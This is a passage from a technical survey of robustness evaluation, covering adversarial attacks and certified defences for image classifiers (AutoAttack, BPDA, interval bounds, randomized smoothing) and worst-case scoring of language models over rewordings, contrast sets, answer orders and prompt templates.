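Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It explores at first with steps as wide as the whole ball, and checks its progress at set checkpoints, the first after 22 of 100 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

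The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The network computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5 points, its probability is 99.3% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but the lead becomes 500 points and the other class's probability falls to about $10^{-217}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the input.

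Croce and Hein therefore propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the ratio doesn't change.

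AutoAttack combines APGD with two older attacks. On CIFAR-10 it runs:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, for 100 steps, aiming for any wrong label.
- **APGD with a targeted version of the ratio loss**, once for each of the nine wrong classes.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by treating the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as if it were flat. It succeeds if that perturbation fits inside the ball.
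- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, running the model up to 5,000 times.

An input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, because a single error anywhere in the neighbourhood makes the input count as wrong. RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

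Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published papers. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models, named after the researchers who trained them.

| Model | Unaltered | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
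| Xiao's group | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang's group | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

No single attack is reliable. Using only the cross-entropy attack would give an accuracy of 89.48% for the model from Pang's group, whose worst-case accuracy is zero. Against the model from Xiao's group, FAB broke no images and Square Attack did best, although Square Attack was the weakest of the four against Mądry's model. Accuracy under the combined attacks can also be lower than under any one of them. FAB left Wang and Zhang's model with 31.19%, but other attacks broke some of the images that FAB had missed, so the combined accuracy was 29.35%.

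AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original figure was 0.03 points lower, but it came from a search with 180 restarts that used far more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

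### Defences that hide gradients

A developer can raise a model's score under a gradient-based attack by making the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to an ordinary network. Almost any tiny change to the input disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. The ball may still contain many images that the model gets wrong.

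The attacker can get around this by running the model with its rounding step but computing the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. The resulting directions are slightly wrong, but usually good enough after many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). More generally, the attacker can replace any part of the network that causes this kind of problem with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient.

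Gradients can also fail when the defence is random, because the gradient points in a different direction on each run. The attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many runs. A defence that involves a long chain of computation can instead make the gradient vanish or explode. In that case, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

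Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the neighbourhood each paper had chosen, and accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

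They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Enlarging the ball does not increase the number of successes.

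The results for the model from Xiao's group clearly show the second sign, since Square Attack beat all three gradient-based attacks. But a defence can hide its gradients without showing any of the signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had started to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case.

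In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues deal with the problem partly by excluding models that have zero gradients, give random outputs, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. They also flag models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and invite outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence. The leaderboard lists the AutoAttack score next to the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score that any valid attack has produced.

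The entries for MeanSparse show why both columns are necessary. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in the network's internal values. The version in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under APGD with BPDA. Two CIFAR-10 versions follow the same pattern.

| Data set | Network without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
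|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add between one and just over two points of accuracy. Under the stronger attack, all three networks with MeanSparse score lower than they did without it under AutoAttack. These results leave no evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust. They do not prove that it makes one less robust either, because the figures are all upper bounds and come from different attacks.

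Accuracy fell further for another CIFAR-10 entry, which extended an existing network with a block that solves a differential equation. The modified network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Evaluators then computed perturbations on the original network, where gradients work normally, and tested the modified network on the perturbed images. Its accuracy dropped to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

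Some researchers now plan for hidden gradients from the start. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image with typical members of each class. Wang acknowledges that this design hides gradients, so a naive evaluation would overstate the classifier's robustness. Wang therefore attacks several substitute models, including the ordinary classifier that the new one replaces, and tests the resulting images on the real model. This is a much better test than AutoAttack alone, but Wang designed both the defence and the attack, and outsiders have often broken defences that survived their developers' own tests.

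### How AttackBench compares attacks

A weak attack makes models look more robust than they are, so evaluators need to know which attacks are strong. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks instead of models. Published success rates are not fairly comparable, because researchers test attacks on different models, at different radii and with different amounts of computation.

AttackBench gives every attack the same budget of queries, counting both model runs and gradient computations. The software keeps the best perturbation found within the budget, even if the attack's last step produced a worse one. For each attack, it plots the model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation. Another curve shows the best known result, which is the lowest accuracy that any tested attack achieves at each size. An attack's local optimality depends on the area between its curve and the best known one, rescaled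 so that 1 means no gap. Its global optimality is its average local optimality over all the models.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, summarises results for 102 attacks, nine networks and two data sets. A small group of attacks, including APGD, did consistently well. More worryingly, the same attack can be strong or weak depending on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to small details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A report that a model "survived APGD" is therefore incomplete if it doesn't say which implementation was used.

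Even a perfect optimality score would show only that an attack matches the best of those tested. If all 102 attacks miss the same failure, that failure does not appear in the comparison curve.

### Proofs with intervals

A proof of robustness does not depend on how good anyone's attack is. Interval bound propagation is a simple way to produce one, and Gowal and colleagues used it to train networks that are easier to certify.

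The evaluator replaces each colour value by an interval, for instance from 8 levels below the original to 8 levels above it. The next step is to compute, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each of the network's internal values. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant, $z' = Wz + b$. If the inputs have interval midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

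$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Between these layers, networks apply functions that never decrease, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For those, the evaluator applies the function to both ends of each interval. After the last layer, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the model is right on the whole ball. The computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

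The proof is valid because the intervals always contain the true values, but the intervals are often much too wide. Suppose a network copies an input $x$, between −1 and 1, into two internal values $a$ and $b$, and the correct class's lead is $1 + a - b$. Since $a$ and $b$ are equal, the lead is always 1 and the network never errs. Interval arithmetic lets $a$ and $b$ vary separately, so it includes impossible cases such as $a = -1$ with $b = 1$. It gives a lead anywhere from −1 to 3, and the proof fails. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

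Gowal and colleagues reduced the slack by training the network on its own bounds. They computed a loss with the correct class at its lowest possible score and every other class at its highest, and added it to the ordinary loss. They started with a radius of zero and increased it gradually, since training was otherwise unstable. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, they proved that the network classified 32.04% of test images correctly everywhere within that radius, compared with 21.78% in earlier work.

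To get those figures, they checked the finished networks with an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, and counted an image as a failure if the solver could not settle it in that time. Exact solvers avoid the slack, but in the worst case they have to go through every combination of cases inside the network. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues certified only 6.13% of images at a radius of just 1/255.

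A proof for an $\ell_\infty$ ball covers every image in the ball, and therefore every attack that stays inside it, including attacks not yet invented. It does not cover a larger radius or changes that leave the ball, such as rotations. Each new photograph needs its own proof. The proof also assumes that the test label is correct for every image in the ball, so if people would label one of those images differently, the proof guarantees that the model gets that image wrong.

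### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify much larger networks without examining their internal workings. They build a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. To classify an image, $g$ makes many noisy copies by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. It runs $f$ on each copy and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often.

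Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ of the distribution below it. Take $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$,

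$$R \approx \frac{0.25}{2}(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.$$

An attacker with this budget could change one colour value by 81 levels, or all 3,072 by about 1.5 levels each. The radius is too small for the standard $\ell_2$ test on CIFAR-10, which requires robustness to changes of size up to 0.5. With the same noise, $f$ would have to return the top class about 97.7% of the time to reach a radius of 0.5.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images from $x$ to $x + \delta$. All the evaluator knows about $f$ is that it returns the top class for at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The worst possible $f$ would place its errors where they do the most damage after the move, which means beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that $f$, the top class's share of the moved cloud is

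$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.25 leaves a share of at least 61%, so the answer cannot change. This minimum falls to one half at a size of 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can guarantee, since some classifier with those probabilities changes its answer just outside it.

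The guarantee applies to $g$, and $f$ may still be fragile when used without the noise. It shows that the prediction stays the same, so an image counts towards certified accuracy only if the prediction is also correct. The formula gives an $\ell_2$ radius, and the corners of the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball for CIFAR-10 are at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74 from its centre, so a certificate of 0.32 covers only a small part of that ball.

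The guarantee is also statistical, because the evaluator has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for its probability. They issued no certificate if that limit was below one half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images should contain no more than about ten bad ones. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the certified radius is about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 in the example.

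This takes 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. A system in everyday use would take fewer samples and would have to abstain from answering when the vote was close. With 100 samples per image, the ImageNet version abstained 12% of the time. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by finding perturbations, even within the certified radius, that nearly tie the vote.

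On full-size ImageNet photographs, where interval methods were not feasible, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise, so average accuracy was 67% for the classifier that did best at 0.5 and 44% for the one that did best at 3.

### Scores in 2026

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for $\ell_\infty$ was still the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. The MeanSparse version of that network came second, because RobustBench ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the highest was 42.66%, from a network presented in 2023.

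The amount of computation required is one likely reason for the lack of progress. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to gain less than three points over the previous record. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images this way would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Closing the gap would therefore require better training methods, not just more computation.

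Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the difference by comparing the average accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of models that had no adversarial training.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Their mean average accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
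| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. It covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture. The gap to the best ordinary model is larger because it also includes differences in network design and training data. That larger gap is still the relevant figure for a company that could use either model.

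The averages include many old models, and the best robust models lose less accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 5.8 points below the best ordinary model and only 1.1 points below the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, which scores 0% under AutoAttack.

Obtaining proofs has meant losing far more accuracy. The largest gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 data, 54.8 points, belongs to the five-layer network with a certified accuracy of 32.24%. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has no such proof, classifies far more correctly even after AutoAttack.

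## The worst case over a list of rewordings or edits

Evaluators of language models usually avoid the search problem by keeping the neighbourhood small. They prepare a few variants of each question, run the model on all of them, and give credit only if every answer is right. Because they test every variant, they get the exact minimum over the list without needing an attack or a proof.

The list is a tiny sample of the ways to word a question, since synonyms alone can give one sentence quadrillions of versions. A model that answers ten versions correctly may still fail on an eleventh, so the score is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over all fair rewordings. Testing on a fixed list resembles a very weak attack that tries the same few changes on every model and never uses the model's answers to choose the next change.

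### HELM's robustness score

Liang and colleagues use such a list in their benchmark, HELM. Their robustness score is worst-case accuracy over the list, which always includes the original text. On HELM tasks that give partial credit, each example counts as the lowest score that any of its versions gets. On NarrativeQA, the credit depends on how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, so TNLG v2's 38.9% is the average of these lowest scores, not the share of questions the model answered correctly in every version.

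In the main experiments, the altered version of a question is the result of four steps:

1. Put the whole text in lower case.
2. Contract phrases such as "it is" to "it's".
3. Try to misspell each word with probability 0.1, using Wikipedia's list of common misspellings.
4. Replace each space with one to three spaces.

Liang and colleagues apply all four steps together to save computation, so the list for each question seems to hold just two versions, the original and the altered one. The misspellings are also random, so the score covers only one of a great many possible sets of typos, and the model might fail on another.

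More accurate models also tended to be more robust, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on both measures. On question answering, models typically lost 5 to 10 points, so TNLG v2's loss of nearly 34 points was exceptional. On a task that asks whether an online comment is toxic, the score of Meta's OPT-175B fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people, and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mention White people. A model that guessed at random on each of two versions of a comment would get both right 25% of the time, so a score of 8.8% suggests that the altered text pushed OPT towards the opposite answer on many comments.

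Liang and colleagues think accuracy and robustness were closely linked partly because of how they measured robustness. That is plausible, since adding only one mildly altered version of each input limits how far the two scores can differ. Scores changed much more when they varied the prompt format, which they tested separately and did not count towards the robustness score. On one question-answering task, the same format gave Anthropic's model 67.3% but lowered BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a text, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it rated each ending separately and 30.2% when all the endings appeared together, as in an exam. A model could therefore have a high robustness score and still be this sensitive to format.

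Liang and colleagues say they measure only local robustness, meaning robustness to changes in the neighbourhood of each test example. They left out distribution shift because measuring it requires labelled sources or groups and information about the training data. They also left out adversarial search, which would have taken too many queries for thirty models.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which created HELM, put the software into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The models discussed here date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the scoring method is still useful.

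### Edits that change the right answer

A model can be robust to rewording because its answers don't depend on the question. If half the answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has 50% accuracy, both on average and in the worst case over any list of rewordings. When each question is paired with an edited version that has the opposite answer, the model gets exactly one question in every pair right, so its consistency, the share of pairs it gets entirely right, is 0%.

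Liang and colleagues therefore use two separate tests. The invariance test makes changes that should not affect the answer, such as typos, and the equivariance test makes edits that should. They had suitable edits for the equivariance test on only two data sets, because a program can add typos but usually cannot edit a question so that its answer changes. On one of these, the yes/no question set BoolQ, the model GPT-J had an accuracy of 55% but answered both a question and its edits correctly only 3.6% of the time. A model that gave nearly the same answer to every question would get similar scores.

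*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses contrast sets, which are small groups of inputs made by editing one test example, usually so that the right answer changes. One task is to identify which event came first in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. Another task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and the editor changes "two" dogs to "three" or replaces one of the photographs.

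Gardner and colleagues wanted to expose shortcuts that raise a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set. Annotators' habits end up in the training and test data alike. In a well-known data set about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur where the answer is yes. A model that learned to answer no whenever "cat" appeared would gain accuracy on the test set without understanding either sentence. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the new examples would have the same gaps.

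The editors were researchers who knew each data set well and in most cases had created it. They listed the skills that the data set should test, then made small edits to examples from the test set to target those skills. They did not check a model's answers while editing, since that would have steered them towards that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, but edits for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each.

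They did this for ten data sets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are seven of the results.

| Data set | Task | Original test set | Edited examples | Consistency | Mean size of a set, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 2.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
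| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| UD English | What does a phrase such as "with forks" modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Each consistency figure is the percentage of sets in which the model got every member right. Some of the other scores are not plain accuracies (DROP's, for instance, gives partial credit), so it is easier to compare scores within a row than between rows.

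The parser in the UD row had scored 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar. The editors changed, for example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the "with" phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. The parser seldom changed its analysis to match edits like this. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relied on whether "demanded" or "talks" goes more naturally with "with", and hardly used the words that follow "with".

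The edited examples might be harder or sloppier than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 originals and their edits in each of four data sets, with nobody answering questions they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (compared with 9.6 for the model), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Harder or faulty questions could account for nearly half of the model's loss on Quoref, but very little of it on IMDb.

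Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Like attacks, these sets can reveal errors near an example but cannot rule them out, because nobody can write and label every possible edit.

### How much consistency an accuracy allows

A model with high accuracy is bound to get many whole pairs right, and one with low accuracy cannot. Consistency is therefore hard to interpret alone. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of all the examples in a collection of pairs. Each wrong answer can spoil at most one pair, so the share of spoiled pairs is at most $2(1-a)$. Each pair that is entirely right uses up two right answers, so the share of such pairs is at most $a$. Hence

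$$\max(0,\, 2a-1) \;\le\; \text{consistency} \;\le\; a.$$

An accuracy of 50% allows any consistency from 0% to 50%, while an accuracy of 90% allows only 80% to 90%.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose relative consistency as a correction. They keep the number of right answers fixed, imagine scattering them at random over the examples, and ask how often the result would be no more consistent than the model. With $n$ pairs and $r$ right answers, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs are entirely right is

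$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{r-2c}\,2^{\,r-2c}}{\binom{2n}{r}}.$$

The denominator counts all the ways to place $r$ right answers among $2n$ examples. In the numerator, the first factor chooses the $c$ pairs that are entirely right. The remaining $r-2c$ right answers must go to different pairs, and the second factor chooses those. In each of them either member could be the right one, which gives the power of two. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the model's own $c$. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite, the chance that an equally accurate model would be more consistent, but the formula and the results use the definition given here.)

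If a model answers eight of the ten inputs in five pairs correctly, the right answers can be arranged in 45 ways. In 40 of these, three pairs are entirely right, and in the other five, four are. A model with three such pairs has a relative consistency of 40/45, or 89%, and one with four has 100%.

Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to four of the models that Gardner and colleagues had tested. The third and fourth columns here can be calculated from the accuracies.

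| Data set | Accuracy over both members | Possible consistency | Expected if scattered at random | Actual consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD English | 55.3% | 10.6–55.3% | 31% | 17.3% | about 0% |
| ROPES | 40.1% | 0–40.1% | 16% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 88.0% | 76.0–88.0% | 77% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| MC-TACO | 26.0% | 0–26.0% | 7% | 8.0% | 95.2% |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency, but the parser's is far below what its accuracy would give if its right answers were scattered at random. This is typical of a model that ignores the edit, since it tends to get one member of each pair right and the other wrong. On PERSPECTRUM, consistency is 78.8%, but scattering the same number of right answers at random would give about 77%.

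A model can have lower relative consistency and still be the better one to use. In another example from Johnson and Marasović, with 100 pairs, one model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and another has 75% accuracy and 55% consistency. The second is the better choice, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. Relative consistency is more useful for comparing training methods, where a researcher wants to know whether a method made the model more consistent or just more accurate.

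The main weakness of relative consistency is that it assumes all examples are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each member of an easy pair and 30% of the time on each member of a hard pair, and half the pairs are easy. Its accuracy is 60%, so scattering its correct answers at random would give an expected consistency of 36%. But even if the model's two answers within each pair are independent, its expected consistency is the average of 81% and 9%, or 45%. With 100 pairs or more, this difference would usually produce a relative consistency near 100%, only because some pairs are harder than others. A very low value like the parser's is therefore more informative than a high one.

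### Answer orders and worst prompts

An evaluator can test a multiple-choice question with its options in every possible order. Four options have 24 orders and five have 120, and reordering them does not change which option is correct. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's "worst accuracy" as 1 if the model picks the correct option in every order tested, and 0 otherwise. This is worst-case accuracy with the tested orders as the neighbourhood.

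Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options. It therefore separates a model that is always right on half the questions from one that is right half the time on every question, which an average over orders does not. With four options, a model that always picks option A averages 25% over all the orders, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. If the evaluator instead took each question's best order, the model would score 100%.

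Goliakova and colleagues ran ten models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on every order of the answer options in 17 tasks. To find a test that needs less computation, they also computed several scores from only a few orders and compared them with the fluctuation rate, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes under at least one order. They first rotated the options, which gives only four orders for four options. Worst accuracy over these orders explained 92% of the variation in the full fluctuation rate, compared with 88% for average accuracy. It was also the best of the nine scores at predicting the fluctuation rate and the original accuracy together. When they chose the orders at random instead, worst accuracy varied noticeably with the choice, so a report should state which orders the evaluator used.

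Testing all 24 orders of the answer options covers only one kind of change. The experiments kept the labels A to D in place and left the question and the worked examples in the prompt unchanged. Goliakova and colleagues cite other work in which models did worse when the labels were rare symbols or ran from D to A. Goliakova and colleagues also took the most probable next token as the answer, and models may be steadier when they write out a full reply.

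Other studies vary the instructions around the question. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviews several of them. Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model scored higher. Cao and colleagues reported that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with the best.

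"Worst prompt" can mean the template with the lowest score over a whole data set, or the worst template for each question. The first gives a higher score whenever different templates fail on different questions, as with model B in the ten-question example. Sadrieh's results suggest this is common. In four models from two families, a single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. On average, 54% of the variability in scores came from particular combinations of template and example, and on two language-understanding tasks the share was above 70%. Reporting only the weakest template's score would miss much of this variability.

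### The number of variants

How quickly the score falls as the list grows depends on whether the model's errors are spread out or concentrated on a few questions. If a model is right on each version of a question with probability $p$, independently of the others, it is right on all $k$ versions with probability $p^k$.

| Chance of being right on one version | $k=2$ | $k=10$ | $k=24$ | $k=120$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
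| 99% | 98% | 90% | 79% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 0.5% | about 0% |

At the other extreme, a model might get every version of 95% of the questions right and every version of the rest wrong. It would score 95% for any $k$. In general, if a model's average accuracy over all versions is $a$, its score can be anywhere from $\max(0,\, 1-k(1-a))$ to $a$, by the same counting argument as for pairs. At 95% average accuracy, the range is 90% to 95% for two versions, 50% to 95% for ten, and 0% to 95% for 24.

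The length of the list can therefore decide which model scores higher. Suppose model C has an independent 95% chance of getting each version of a question right, while model D gets every version right for 80% of the questions and every version wrong for the rest. With two versions, C leads by 90% to 80%, and with four it still leads narrowly. D leads from five versions on, and with ten it leads by 80% to 60%. Scores over lists of different lengths are not comparable, so a score over HELM's two versions can't be compared with one over the 24 orders of a four-option question.

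Real models fall between these extremes. The BoolQ contrast sets have nearly six members on average. If errors were independent, the measured accuracies would give a consistency of around 17%. The model's consistency was 59.0%, so its errors were heavily concentrated in certain sets.

### Rewording or chance

Language models often choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so they can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. A model that is right 95% of the time whatever the wording will get all ten rewordings of a question right about 60% of the time. It would do just as well if the evaluator asked the original question ten times. An evaluator who ran only the rewordings might blame the 35-point drop on wording, even though wording had no effect.

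The remedy is to ask the original question as many times as there are variants, then compare how often all the answers are correct for the repeats and for the rewordings. A lower rate for the rewordings is evidence of sensitivity to wording. Another option is to set the temperature to zero or take the most probable answer, as Goliakova and colleagues did. This removes most of the randomness, but the result then applies to a setting that users may not have.

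An evaluator might instead want the model's success rate on the worst wording of each question. Estimating this rate requires sampling the model repeatedly on each wording, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the true success rate is 95% on each of ten wordings, and each is sampled ten times, there is a 59% chance that at least one wording will score 80% or less. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the samples to pick the worst wording and the other half to score it.

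### Consistency and mastery of a task

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust to rewording once they have mastered a task, and that researchers may not need to measure this kind of robustness as much. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six data sets, testing each example in 24 configurations that combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt and two temperatures. They counted how often a model gave the same answer in all 24.

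Across model and data set pairs, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in this agreement rate. On IMDb, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, agreement ranged from 81% to 94%. If the errors had been independent, agreement would have been 33% to 54%. Agreement was much lower on difficult tasks such as graduate-level science questions.

Their measure counts agreement between answers, right or wrong, so a model that always answered "positive" would get 100%. Agreement is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over the same configurations. They also cite supporting results from a benchmark of questions about tables, which has the same problem. Its robustness score depends on how much a model's score varies between versions of an example, so a model that fails consistently counts as robust. On the benchmark's FinQA data set, the smallest Llama model had the lowest performance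 of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%).

The comparison with independent errors is also easy to pass, because some reviews are harder than others and any model's errors will cluster on them, just as hard pairs raised relative consistency in the earlier example. Because the configurations mix temperatures with wordings, some of the disagreement may come from chance.

By contrast, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) concluded that larger models were more fragile. It tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions. The smaller of two Qwen3 models was stable on 121 of the 152 versions (79.6%) and the larger on 106 (69.7%). Of the two Hermes models, the larger was stable more often (67.1% against 50.7%), but its score changed by more on average.

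The scoring is a bigger concern than the small sample. De Zarzà and colleagues measured how similar each solution's text was to a reference solution, and called a response stable if that similarity changed by less than 0.05. By this measure, a solution with one wrong number could score higher than a correct solution that used a different method. One of their eight versions added a contrast with another scenario, which they acknowledge does not strictly preserve the meaning.

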